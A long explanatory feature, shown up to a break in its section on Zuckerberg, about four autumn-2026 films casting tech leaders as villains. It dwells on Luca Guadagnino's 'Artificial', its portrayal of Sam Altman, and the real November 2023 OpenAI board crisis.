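# Tech CEOs as Villains in Hollywood's Autumn 2026 Films, and the Place of "Artificial" Among Them

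## Which films make up the wave, and who called it one?

Between October and December 2026, four feature films about famous technology leaders open in American cinemas. "The Social Reckoning" is about Mark Zuckerberg, "Musk" is about Elon Musk, "You Can See Everything" is about Elizabeth Holmes, and "Artificial", due on Christmas Day, is about Sam Altman. None is meant to flatter its subject. Journalists began writing about the four as a group in early September, a month before the first one opened, and usually called their central figures "villains". Here, a villain is a central figure whom the film portrays as causing serious harm by their own choices and does not excuse. "The wave" means these four films only, although several commentators chose a different set.

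Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its board fired him in November 2023 and took him back within days. Zuckerberg started Facebook in 2004 as a student at Harvard and still heads its parent company, Meta, which also owns Instagram and WhatsApp. Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, controls the social network X (once Twitter), and helped found OpenAI. He also led a cost-cutting drive inside the second Trump administration, and by autumn 2026 he was the world's only trillionaire. Unlike the other three, who still run very large companies, Holmes is a former tech CEO. She founded Theranos, a start-up that promised to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. The technology did not work, and she is in prison after a jury convicted her of fraud.

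| Film | Subject | Makers | Form | US distributor | First shown | US release (2026) | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Social Reckoning" | Zuckerberg and the 2021 leak of Facebook's internal documents | Aaron Sorkin (writer and director); Jeremy Strong plays Zuckerberg | Drama | Sony Pictures | To critics, by 6 October | 9 October | Social media |
| "Musk" | Musk's rise, companies and politics | Alex Gibney (director) | Documentary | Bleecker Street | Venice Film Festival, 8 September | A few cinemas by 11 October; nationwide 16 October | Several, from rockets to social media |
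| "You Can See Everything" | Holmes in the weeks before prison, and after | Nathan Fielder and Lance Oppenheim (directors) | Experimental documentary | A24 | Telluride Film Festival, 6 September; New York Film Festival, 30 September | 16 October | Medical testing |
| "Artificial" | Altman and OpenAI | Luca Guadagnino (director), Simon Rich (writer); Andrew Garfield plays Altman | Drama | Neon | Premiered by 6 October | 25 December | Artificial intelligence |

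A distributor markets a finished film and gets it into cinemas, and it is often not the company that paid to make the film. Amazon paid for the whole production of "Artificial" but then withdrew, and Neon took over as distributor. The two dramas are fact-based, meaning that actors play real people and the writers are free to invent dialogue and rearrange time. Sorkin took some liberties with the chronology of the Facebook leak, according to *Silicon Valley's horror shows* (Pandey, 2026), a roundup for the news site Axios. Of the two documentaries, "Musk" runs for 225 minutes, and "You Can See Everything", which its directors made in secret over three years, runs for nearly three hours.

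Only one of the four films, "Artificial", is mainly about an AI company, which makes it harder to read the wave as a verdict on AI companies. Gibney's film has reason to touch on AI, since Musk's career included OpenAI, but it also has to cover rockets and a presidential election. The Theranos film is about a company that sold blood tests. "The Social Reckoning" criticises what social media did to teenagers and to politics, and the leak at its centre happened a year before ChatGPT existed, though the algorithm that ranks Facebook posts is arguably a kind of AI.

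### How the idea spread

All four films were on the list from the first day, 8 September, when Gizmodo published *Tech CEOs Are This Fall's Favorite Movie Villains*. The article is a viewing guide with release dates. Its half-joking premise is that film villains now come with backstories that explain how they went wrong, so it is a relief to get some who are plainly unsympathetic. Almost no one had seen the films when the label appeared. "Musk" premiered in Venice that same day, the Holmes film had screened as a surprise in Telluride two days earlier, and "Artificial" had only a trailer.

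A day later Meredith Blake, the culture columnist of the American politics site The Contrarian, included the same four in a much longer list of films about the ruling class. By 12 September a version of the idea had reached Arabic readers. Al Bayan's *هل أصبح مليارديرات التكنولوجيا «الأشرار» الجدد في هوليوود؟* ("Have tech billionaires become Hollywood's new 'villains'?", 2026) relayed a Washington Post column by Monica Hesse.

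Most of the rest appeared in the fortnight around 9 October, when "The Social Reckoning" opened. On 5 October, Sottile (2026) named the four films and offered an explanation for them in *Hollywood turns on big tech*, written for CNN. Katie Drummond, the editor of the technology magazine WIRED, told Sottile that many Americans resent watching very rich people push technology on them that they don't necessarily want, and have few outlets for saying so. Altman had told the business channel CNBC that the trailer for "Artificial" looked like "an awful movie", though he supported people's creativity.

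M.G. Siegler's column followed on 6 October and Politico's article no later than the 7th. Pandey's piece of 11 October contrasted the new films with older ones such as "Jobs", which celebrated founders. It quoted Margaret O'Mara, a historian of Silicon Valley at the University of Washington, who compared the public's feeling for technology to the kind of ardent love affair that ends fast. The next day, in The A.V. Club's *Hollywood's finally ready to show the true face of tech villains*, the critic Monica Castillo also used a romantic comparison, calling the films "breakup movies". Castillo thought the Silicon Valley genius had become more like the Bond villain, who is either ridiculous or a robotic judge and executioner. Later in the month, Zeitchik (2026), in the Hollywood Reporter column *How ‘You Can See Everything’ Exacts Hollywood’s Revenge on Big Tech*, described the wave as storytellers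 finally getting back at engineers.

Many outlets described the wave, but not all of them did so independently. Al Bayan was relaying the Washington Post, and other sites reprinted Sottile and Zeitchik. The release calendar also explains much of the October cluster, since a film opening on a Friday gives every culture desk a reason to write that week. The basic observation wasn't new either. In February, Kelly (2026) had already called the awful tech person a worn-out trope in *‘Are we the baddies?’*, an article for the European start-up publication Sifted. The autumn pieces could add that four films depicting four real, living people were coming out in a single season.

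### Siegler's argument

*Tech CEOs* (Siegler, 2026) makes the fullest case for treating the four films as one wave. Siegler, a former venture investor who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, begins with the possibility of coincidence. Hollywood has released very similar films in the same season before, such as the volcano films "Dante's Peak" and "Volcano" in 1997 and the asteroid and comet films "Armageddon" and "Deep Impact" in 1998. But those came in pairs, while in 2026 there were four films, and they had little in common as filmmaking: two were dramas, one was a documentary of nearly four hours, and one was halfway between documentary and performance art.

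According to Siegler, the films share an enemy, and each attacks a different part of it: AI, social networks, "Founder Mode", and the start-up ethos of faking it until you make it. Founder Mode is Silicon Valley slang, popular since a 2024 essay by the investor Paul Graham, for a founder personally controlling the whole company instead of leaving it to managers. Its admirers think this is how great companies get built, and the worship of founders goes along with it. Faking it until you make it means selling a product as though it worked while the engineers are still trying to get it to work, and Theranos is the standard example of how badly that can end. Siegler does not say which film attacks which part, but the order of the list fits "Artificial", "The Social Reckoning", "Musk" and "You Can See Everything". Together, the films attack nearly the entire technology business.

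The other half of Siegler's argument is about who is to blame. Hollywood has long distrusted technology, and Siegler reads even "Her", the 2013 romance between a man and his operating system, as a thinly disguised comment on how cold such connections would be. In the familiar version of the story, though, the threat is the machine itself, like the killer robot in the "Terminator" films. The 2026 films, Siegler writes, are "searching for Dr. Frankenstein, not his monster." They focus on who built the technology and what sort of person that was.

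This fits some of the films better than others. It suits "The Social Reckoning" well. In Castillo's account of that film, the whistleblower's warnings have no effect because the algorithm is working exactly as Zuckerberg ordered, favouring whatever people share and react to, which makes him responsible for what it does. It also suits "Artificial", at least as Neon markets it. The distributor's synopsis, which Pandey quotes, describes a battle over who should control the technology. With Holmes, the distinction between monster and inventor mostly disappears. Theranos's machine was harmful because it didn't do what she said it did, so the inventor is the only possible villain.

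Siegler also had less evidence than the column's confident tone suggests. The column came out three days before the first of the films opened, and it relies on trailers, early reviews and the directors' reputations. Siegler wondered whether "You Can See Everything" might start a comeback for Holmes, or give her the antihero's glamour that "The Social Network", Sorkin's 2010 film about Facebook's founding, gave Zuckerberg. If it did, perhaps only three of the wave's four films would have a villain. The column's boldest claim, that people already uneasy about the tech industry would probably hate it afterwards, is a forecast about audiences, and early buzz among critics is weak support for it.

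### Politico's article and Vesti's summary

On the evening of 7 October in Washington, already the 8th in Moscow, the Russian news site Vesti published a short item with a headline to the effect that Hollywood increasingly portrays the heads of technology corporations as villains. The item, *СМИ* ("Media") (Karymova, 2026), attributes this thesis to Politico, the American political news outlet, and offers no judgement of the films beyond Politico's. Vesti belongs to the state-owned All-Russia State Television and Radio Broadcasting Company (VGTRK).

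According to Karymova, Politico argues that the new films show Zuckerberg, Altman, Musk and Holmes as, to varying degrees, self-interested, irresponsible, cowardly, cruel or worse. It adds that the films arrive at a tense time, when the growing power of AI is feeding existential dread, court cases are drawing attention to the harms of social media, and the founders' closeness to the Trump administration is raising worries about their political influence.

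Vesti's arrangement of the item gives Russian readers a story about America finding its enemies at home, and rather little about the films. Right after the opening sentence, before naming any of the four people, Karymova reports that American filmmakers for many years preferred to find their villains abroad, in Russia, China and the Middle East, and have only now turned on the heads of technology companies. The item gives no film titles. It closes with links to two earlier Vesti stories, neither about cinema. In one, Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, warns that AI could threaten all of humanity. In the other, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, compares the heads of AI companies to Hannibal Lecter, because they ask others to stop them before they do something terrible.

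Karymova credits the remark about foreign villains to Politico, and there is no particular reason to doubt this, because American film writers had made the same comparison before. In March 2023 Coyle, the Associated Press film writer, called Silicon Valley perhaps Hollywood's richest source of antagonists since Soviet-era Russia. Vesti, a state broadcaster, did choose what to take from the longer American article, and it put the part about Russia near the top. Because the item repeats Politico's opinion, it isn't independent evidence about the wave.

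### Three films, four, or more

Gizmodo, Siegler, Pandey, Zeitchik and Politico (through Karymova) all count the same four. Castillo counts three, leaving out Holmes. Much of the coverage abroad seems to do the same, judging by its presentation. Three articles give the same three men the most prominence: *Hollywood takes aim at Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman over AI fears* (The News International, Pakistan, 2026), Almeida's *Zuckerberg, Musk e Altman* (Veja, Brazil, 2026) and *Hollywood’un yeni kötüleri*, or "Hollywood's new villains" (Euronews, Turkish edition, 2026).

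We can only guess why Holmes drops out. Castillo complains about businessmen who shirk responsibility when their products hurt people, but Holmes is serving a prison sentence. Her company also no longer exists, so less is at stake in disliking her. It may also matter that early viewers of "You Can See Everything" urged others to go in knowing as little as possible, which makes the film hard to use as an example.

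Other writers made the list longer. Sottile added "The Altruists", a Netflix series rather than a film, about Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder now in prison. Blake's list is much broader. Her column in The Contrarian begins with the English Peasants' Revolt of 1381, the subject of Paul Greengrass's "The Uprising", which opened in September with Andrew Garfield, who also plays Altman, as a rebel leader. She also includes "Ink", Danny Boyle's drama about Rupert Murdoch buying the British newspaper The Sun in 1969, and "Coyote vs. Acme", in which a cartoon coyote sues the maker of his defective gadgets. The theme of her list is anger at the rich and powerful, and technology is incidental. Blake doubts that every film on it expresses that anger, since an early reaction from the BBC described the Murdoch of "Ink" as a fearless rebel.

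The choice of list largely determines what the films seem to be about. On Blake's list, AI is one grievance among many in a year of resentment against elites. If Holmes is left off the list of four, the three remaining men all run companies that build AI, whatever the films about them focus on, and a headline about "AI fears" starts to look natural. The AI reading had reached TIME magazine by 12 November, six weeks before the opening of the only one of the four films that is mainly about an AI company. In *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, Chow (2026) raised the possibility that so many films about tech villains could damage the tech industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood.

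## How does "Artificial" portray Sam Altman and OpenAI?

The plot of "Artificial" leads up to five days in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back. The people involved still disagree about why it happened, so knowing the real events helps in judging the film.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, including Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, said they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that project came close to building human-level AI first. A year later the laboratory added a for-profit arm so that it could raise money, and Microsoft eventually committed about $13 billion. The nonprofit's board kept legal control. Its members owed their duty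 to the mission, not to investors, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive at any time.

By autumn 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. For weeks Sutskever had been discreetly discussing with the outsiders whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company, and he sent them secret memos about it. Two years later, under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that one memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

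On Friday 17 November, around midday in San Francisco, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman on a video call while he was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race. The four also removed Brockman as chair of the board, and he quit the company within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the firing only minutes before the public did.

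On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that Altman was fired because of a breakdown in communication, not because of malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. Many employees had money at stake because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

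Altman returned to headquarters on Sunday to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's badge. The talks failed. Murati wanted Altman back, and that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

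That gave OpenAI's employees somewhere to go. On Monday they published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and more than 700 of about 770 eventually signed it. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

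Later accounts of why the board fired Altman differ. In March 2024, a law firm that OpenAI had hired reported that the cause was a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Toner gave a harsher account in May 2024, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Sutskever left OpenAI that month and then founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence.

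### From a Toronto laboratory to the boardroom

"Artificial" covers two decades, though advance publicity made it sound like a film about those five days. *NYFF 2026*, a festival report by the critic Godfrey Cheshire (2026) for RogerEbert.com, gives the fullest outline. The story begins in Toronto in 2003, when Sutskever (Yura Borisov), a 17-year-old from Russia, walks into the laboratory of Geoffrey Hinton (Mark Rylance), a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize. Hinton likes him at once, and their partnership eventually takes them both to Google. More than ten years later, their work attracts Altman (Andrew Garfield) and his friend Musk (Ike Barinholtz). Altman recognizes Sutskever's talent and offers him a venture that will do immeasurable good for humanity and also make its founders rich.

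The film shows OpenAI's culture between its founding and the crisis of 2023 as fast and celebratory, with young people forcing through a technology that nobody understands. (Cheshire dates the founding to 2016, but it was in 2015.) The climax pits Altman against Sutskever and the board.

Monica Castillo describes more of the characters' motives in The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026). Sutskever dreams of computers that think for themselves. Hinton, his professor and then his boss at Google, holds him back because he wants to know that such power is safe before anyone builds it. Sutskever feels undervalued at Google, and Altman offers him a way out. The new company starts with ethical ideals, but Altman soon pushes it to grow at their expense. Sutskever then has to stand up to Altman, who has been his loudest supporter, knowing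 that this may wreck the company.

Castillo thinks Sutskever is the emotional center of the film and that the science comes second to the human drama. Audiences therefore meet Altman in the middle of a sales pitch, through the man he is recruiting, and are charmed along with Sutskever before they find out what the charm was for.

### How the film makes Altman a villain

In the film, Altman gets his way mainly through persuasion. In *The Reviews Are In*, a roundup of first reviews for Gizmodo, Dellinger (2026) quotes TheWrap's critic, who called Garfield's character a "master of seduction in all respects", and reports that the Financial Times also noted how he repeatedly wins over believers and sceptics. Guadagnino films persuasion as something physical. When Altman embraces the awkward Sutskever and welcomes him into the group, the camera closes in on his hand. Castillo also noticed how often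 the characters, Altman above all, have to squint or shield their eyes from the California sun. She suggests that the director and his cinematographer, Malik Hassan Sayeed, were trying to throw light on backroom deals.

Sutskever is the ideal target for this kind of persuasion because he believes AI will bring humanity tremendous benefits, and Altman knows how to use that belief to steer him. Castillo describes Borisov's Sutskever as so painfully earnest that he can't lie, even with the company's future at stake. The trailers, by contrast, present Altman as a man who lies almost constantly. Adario Strange (2026) titled his MARS Magazine article *Sam Altman Can’t Stop Lying in the Explosive Final Trailer for ‘Artificial’*.

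That trailer, from November, has the film's bluntest image of Altman as a negligent boss. His team begs him to take safety more seriously, and the camera reveals that he is half listening while playing Candy Crush on his phone. In another scene he protests that he is no scientist. Strange took both moments as an attack on the idea that Altman is an engineer rather than a gifted salesperson. The September teaser was more grandiose. The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield plots the fall of countries in the Artificial teaser* describes Garfield walking down icy blue corridors lined with automatic weapons and promising that countries will fall and industries will collapse.

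A trailer isn't a fair sample of a film because it collects the most lurid moments, but critics who had watched all of "Artificial" used similar language. The Hollywood Reporter's critic saw a "glint of sociopathic madness" in Garfield's eyes. IndieWire's critic compared him to a cross between Regina George, the queen bee of the high-school comedy "Mean Girls", and Agent Smith, the relentless computer program in "The Matrix". Cheshire, who liked the film very much, called this Altman "a gifted leader and a quasi-sociopath".

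But Cheshire also wrote that "Artificial" doesn't seem like an indictment of the people producing AI. He found it an engaging and often funny portrait of one part of their culture, and stressed that it predicts neither utopia nor dystopia. Other critics disagreed. Castillo wrote that Guadagnino and his writer, Simon Rich, don't look kindly on a man who bet everything on speed over safety, and Dellinger concluded from the early reviews that the film combines some human understanding with deep contempt. The critics may disagree partly because Cheshire was writing about the industry. His description of Altman himself, as duplicitous and nearly a sociopath, is about as harsh as anyone's.

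The film contrasts Sutskever with Altman, but Sutskever isn't cautious either. Castillo calls him "the man who could not wait for tomorrow's progress". The story proves Hinton's doubts right, and a hippie-like figure played by Jason Schwartzman gives another warning. Sutskever leaves Hinton, his careful mentor, for the reckless Altman because Altman lets him build what he wants, so he is partly responsible for what follows. Altman seems to get most of the blame because, unlike Sutskever, he doesn't mean well.

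### Musk and the comic tone

Musk appears in "Artificial" as OpenAI's other famous founder, sceptical at first of the young scientist Altman is courting. Barinholtz, a comedian, plays him broadly, and critics disagreed about his performance more than any other part of the film. In Dellinger's roundup, Variety's critic loved it and thought it landed "just this side of caricature", while the Financial Times described a ready-made "Saturday Night Live" parody. Cheshire found it so cartoonish that it almost doesn't work.

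Cheshire places the performances along a semicircle, with Borisov's realistic Sutskever at one end, Barinholtz's cartoonish Musk at the other, and Garfield's Altman in between, borrowing from both. One effect is that Musk is comic while Altman is menacing. The real Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and had no part in the decisions of November 2023, so there is less need for the story to make him frightening.

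The comedy comes naturally to Rich, who used to write for "Saturday Night Live" and created the comedy series "Miracle Workers". He also had a serious motive, telling the audience after the New York premiere that he had worried about AI since a childhood friend warned him of its dangers. Guadagnino, the Italian director of "Call Me by Your Name" and "Challengers", shot most of the film in San Francisco. In an interview quoted in The People's Movies' *Guadagnino “Unsurprised” At Amazon Dropping New AI Movie*, he recalled silent self-driving cars passing homeless people and fentanyl users, and called it the perfect image of his theme. Reshoots later made the film "markedly darker" than the original script, according to Dark Horizons' *First Trailer*. The score, by Damon Albarn of the band Blur, sounded to Castillo like a funeral dirge.

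Reviewers had trouble deciding what sort of film "Artificial" is. Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificialʼ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, found it compelling more for human ambition, fear and the desire for control than for AI. Yorke (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, called Garfield "diabolical" and wrote that the film uncovers the rot at the heart of the American dream.

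Many critics compared "Artificial" with "The Social Network", partly because Garfield is in both films; in 2010 he played the co-founder whom Zuckerberg pushes out. Mike Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, proposed a more useful comparison with Martin Scorsese's "The Wolf of Wall Street". Ryan thought that David Fincher, the director of "The Social Network", had something close to reverence for its Zuckerberg, a focused and wounded young man. Garfield's Altman, a "dirtbag party boy" who happens to be in charge of humanity's future, reminded Ryan more of Scorsese's crooked stockbroker. Ryan also recalled the argument over whether Scorsese's film made its swindler look cool, and said he still had mixed feelings about it. Because "Artificial" depends on its villain being seductive, it too may make him appealing to some viewers.

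### Reviews from New York and London

"Artificial" had its world premiere at the New York Film Festival on 5 October and a gala screening at the London Film Festival on 11 October, as Screen Daily had reported it would. The British Film Institute, which runs the London festival, billed its screening as the international premiere.

On 6 October, 92% of the film's reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were favourable (11 of only 12). That percentage doesn't measure how much the critics liked it. Castillo's review of 10 October, with a grade of B, counts as favourable, and so does Cheshire's of 13 October, which is close to rapturous and describes the film as arguably Guadagnino's best and possibly the most important drama of the year. TIME's critic, Stephanie Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found it despairing but also exhilarating. Joey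 Magidson (2026), in *NYFF Film Review* on Awards Radar, found it both funny and terrifying.

Hannah Wales (2026) enjoyed the London screening. In *Artificial LFF review*, written for her site Miss Flicks, she says the film restored her faith in Guadagnino after his previous one, "After the Hunt", disappointed her. Cheshire also thought it much better than "After the Hunt". The new film may have benefited a little from being compared with a weaker one.

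Some critics were less impressed. The Financial Times expected Garfield to get an award nomination but complained that he "lacks a certain spooky visionary vibe". The complaint matters because it is harder to understand why clever people followed Altman if he has no vision. Dellinger wondered whether the lack of vision was deliberate and reflected the filmmakers' opinion of Altman. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) ran under the headline "Artificial Doesn't Make a Bigger Splash", a pun on the title of Guadagnino's 2015 film.

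The sharpest early objection concerned only the trailer. Technology journalist Reed Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama*, published by the news site Semafor on 9 September, that the filmmakers had turned a great start-up drama into a Bond film without James Bond, which was bound to be less interesting than reality. Judging by the reviews, the finished film has more of the start-up drama than the trailer promised. The A.V. Club also made the Bond comparison about the teaser, and Castillo's review describes Altman in its subheading as a "manipulative Bond villain".

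The news also contributed to some of the enthusiasm in October. A month before the premiere, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said in a public statement that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Cheshire quoted the statement at length, called the premiere "eerily timely" and wished the film could open the next day. Jason Adams's (2026) review for Pajiba, *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI*, begins with a fifty-foot statue of Prometheus that had just gone up near Musk's launch site in Texas. Critics who were already worried about AI were reviewing a film that supported their concerns, and the public may be in a different mood in late December.

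### How accurate is it?

Cheshire thought Rich had clearly studied the subject in depth, and that the script felt authentic even though it had to condense a complicated story. Several scenes and characterisations can also be compared with what the real people have said and done.

In one shot of the trailer, Garfield's Altman enters a bunker with firearms on the walls. The real Altman says that no such place exists, but in a 2016 magazine profile by Tad Friend, he said that he prepared for disaster and had guns, gold, gas masks and a piece of land in Big Sur that he could fly to. The filmmakers appear to have invented the room and taken the guns from Altman's own account. The apocalyptic lines in the teaser have a similar basis. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Altman told an interviewer, more or less as a joke, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there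 would be great companies in the meantime.

Hinton's early caution fits the record less well. In Castillo's account, he is already holding Sutskever back over safety while both are at Google, which means before the end of 2015. The real Hinton became a prominent voice on the dangers of AI only when he left Google in May 2023. He said then that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. Although he had worried earlier about what governments might do with AI, the film seems to have him express many of his 2023 opinions in 2015, which makes him a wise father figure for Sutskever to disobey.

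The film's Sutskever, who can't lie, is also simpler than the real one. The real Sutskever spent weeks secretly discussing Altman's removal, and he testified that he sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He had good reason for secrecy if he was right about Altman, but he was capable of planning a coup. Three days after carrying it out, he signed the letter demanding the board's resignation. This strange reversal could have come from remorse, fear that the company would collapse, or pressure from friends, and a wholly innocent character makes it look more straightforward than it was.

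The most important question about the film's accuracy is whether the crisis was about safety at all. In the film, Altman stands for speed and Sutskever ends up standing for the ideals that speed has damaged. The real board complained of a lack of candour. Lightcap, Shear and the law firm each said that safety was not the reason for the firing, although all three were working for OpenAI and had an interest in calming things down. Toner's claim about false information on safety procedures and Jan Leike's resignation suggest that safety was a concern. Leike, who had led a team with Sutskever on how to control AI systems smarter than people, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". So insiders do support the film's general charge against OpenAI. But that charge explains why four directors acted on one particular Friday less well than the charge that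 Altman misled them, which the film also makes.

The Candy Crush scene looks entirely invented, a visual joke about a boss who doesn't care. The film probably also rearranges the showdown between Altman and the board. The board fired him on a video call, although he did come to headquarters to negotiate two days later. Such changes are common in fact-based dramas. "Artificial" is a satire that follows the main sequence of events but exaggerates the people in it, so audiences can trust its account of events more than its characterizations.

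### What Altman has said about it

Altman has responded with mild disdain. He dismissed the trailer on CNBC, then gave Vanity Fair a longer answer in an interview published around the day of the premiere. "I don't think they're going for accuracy," he said, as quoted by Stern (2026) in *Sam Altman Reacts to Andrew Garfield's 'Artificial' Imitation*, for the celebrity news site Just Jared. Judging only from the trailer, he added that the filmmakers were trying to make a good movie and that maybe it would be good. The one specific error he named was the bunker, though he conceded that he has a "survivalist mindset" and a ranch that can run off the grid. In the answers that Stern relays, he did not address the charge that he deceives people, which is the subject of the film.

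Altman also denied any involvement in Amazon's decision to drop the film. *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon’s Decision* (Welch, 2026) quotes him as saying that he never spoke to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, about it.

Altman thought the film got only his walk right, and he said he had seen it for himself. He had ignored notices about filming on his street, he said, and one morning he went out for coffee and found cameras and Garfield, dressed like him and carrying the same kind of backpack. They waved at each other and moved on. A month later Garfield denied it, saying "I wasn't there," according to Italiano (2026) in *'I Wasn't There'*, an article for the website BroBible. Perhaps Altman waved at a stand-in. The dispute is trivial, but it is awkward for Altman because the film is about his honesty.

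### How well does it fit the wave?

Altman mostly qualifies as one of the wave's villains. Nothing in the reviews suggests that the film excuses him, but the serious harm is less clear. Facebook's whistleblower described damage to teenagers that had already happened, and Theranos gave patients false test results. The story of "Artificial" effectively stops in 2023, and Cheshire says that it makes no predictions. By then Altman has betrayed a colleague and bent a charity's mission towards growth. Audiences have to imagine the much larger harm he might cause later, which leads critics to use words like "horror" and "doom", from what they already believe about AI.

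Siegler's idea that the 2026 films are looking for Dr. Frankenstein also doesn't quite fit "Artificial". Sutskever builds the creature, and the film presents him as someone to pity. The villain is Altman, who raises the money, recruits the talent and sells the result. Strange compared this to Apple, where many people credited Steve Jobs with engineering that Steve Wozniak had done. A film like this can present AI research favorably while condemning the AI business, and its sympathy for Sutskever, who went on to found another AI company, suggests that it does.

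"Artificial" is still the most relevant of the four films to questions about AI companies, because it is about who should control the technology. Cheshire left wondering whether people really want the planet's future in Altman's hands. The events of November 2023 raise a harder version of that question. On paper, OpenAI's board already had the power to fire its chief executive and no duty to make anyone money. The board fired Altman but had to reinstate him within five days, because the employees could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Altman's charm helped him, but so did an $86 billion share sale and the board's failure to explain itself.

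The film's emphasis suggests that the trouble is Altman's character, in which case a more honest chief executive would fix much of it. But an honest one might not do much better if the trouble is that no board can restrain a company once its staff and its largest investor want to go faster. Cheshire thinks the film makes a strong case that personality and ego shape how AI enters the world. A two-hour drama with a great part for Andrew Garfield was likely to make that case better than the one about boards.

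## How do the other three films portray Zuckerberg, Musk and Holmes?

In Aaron Sorkin's drama "The Social Reckoning", Facebook's staff find out that the site is harming people, and Mark Zuckerberg doesn't order them to fix it, though he is the only person who could. The film relies on his power at Meta, where his special shares carry most of the votes and no board can fire him. He is therefore responsible for what Facebook does in a way that Altman is not for OpenAI.

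### The Haugen leak

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in June 2019 as a product manager working on election misinformation. After the US election of November 2020, the company broke up her group. She spent her last months at the company photographing internal documents on her screen, and gave them to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper began publishing its series "The Facebook Files" in September 2021. Haugen revealed her identity on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate committee two days later.

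The leak did so much damage because the documents recorded what Facebook's own researchers had told its managers. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. In other documents, staff warned that a 2018 change to the algorithm that ranks posts was rewarding outrage by giving extra weight to comments and reshares. Cremona (2026), in *The Bear star explains which aspect of The Social Reckoning true story*, an article for the British magazine Radio Times, writes that the film also covers findings that the algorithm was pushing people towards extremist groups and that misinformation was spreading without proper fact-checking, even in political advertisements.

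Sorkin starts the story in 2019. *'The Social Reckoning' Doesn’t Reckon With Much Of Anything* (Bui, 2026) describes how Haugen (Mikey Madison) finds a video that a once progressive friend has posted in a right-wing group. The friend, drunk, complains that police officers from ethnic minorities are targeting her because she is white. Haugen searches Facebook's systems to find out how this happened and discovers repeated warnings that the algorithm has radicalized a large share of users. Nobody at work will listen, so she turns to Horwitz (Jeremy Allen White).

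Previews had described the film as mainly about young people's wellbeing, but critics who saw it wrote more about politics. According to Monica Castillo of The A.V. Club, Sorkin directly links misinformation on Facebook, the growth of far-right groups and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. When the people around Zuckerberg demand that he act, he insists that his company is not in the business of censorship.

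### Why Sorkin came back

When Sorkin wrote "The Social Network", he said he knew about as much about Facebook as he did about carburetors, Coyle recalls in *Aaron Sorkin hits refresh on Facebook in ‘The Social Reckoning’*. Coyle also quotes him as saying that Facebook used to be a way of keeping up with people from high school and is "something much different now". Sorkin told Vanity Fair (2026) that the earlier film was about the invention of Facebook and the new one is about "what it's become". According to the headline of Taylor (2026), *Aaron Sorkin Insists ‘The Social Reckoning’ Is Not a Sequel*, he insists that the new film is not a sequel but knows people will probably think it is.

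Sorkin's original motive was political. In 2024 he said on a podcast that he blamed Facebook for 6 January, and according to the blog Disassociated, his first idea for a second film centred on the riot. By 2026 he had gone further. Marthoz (2026) reports in *The Social Reckoning. Assessing its lessons for journalism* that he told the French weekly Le Nouvel Obs that Donald Trump would never have been elected without Facebook's algorithms.

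The leaked documents can't support a claim that large. They are much better evidence that Facebook knew about a risk and didn't act on it than that the risk decided an election. The ranking change that worried Facebook's staff dates from 2018, more than a year after Trump first won. It is also hard to show how much any ranking system changes people's politics. In experiments around the 2020 election, academics working with Meta replaced users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months and found no significant effect on how polarized the users were. Three months is a short time to undo years of reading, so these results don't clear Facebook.

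### Strong's Zuckerberg and Eisenberg's

Jesse Eisenberg, who played Zuckerberg in 2010, turned the part down this time. Sorkin, quoted in The Contrarian, said this was because Eisenberg dislikes young fans approaching him in airports and asking him to sign business cards with a rude boast from the first film. Jeremy Strong, best known as a media heir in the series "Succession", took over the role.

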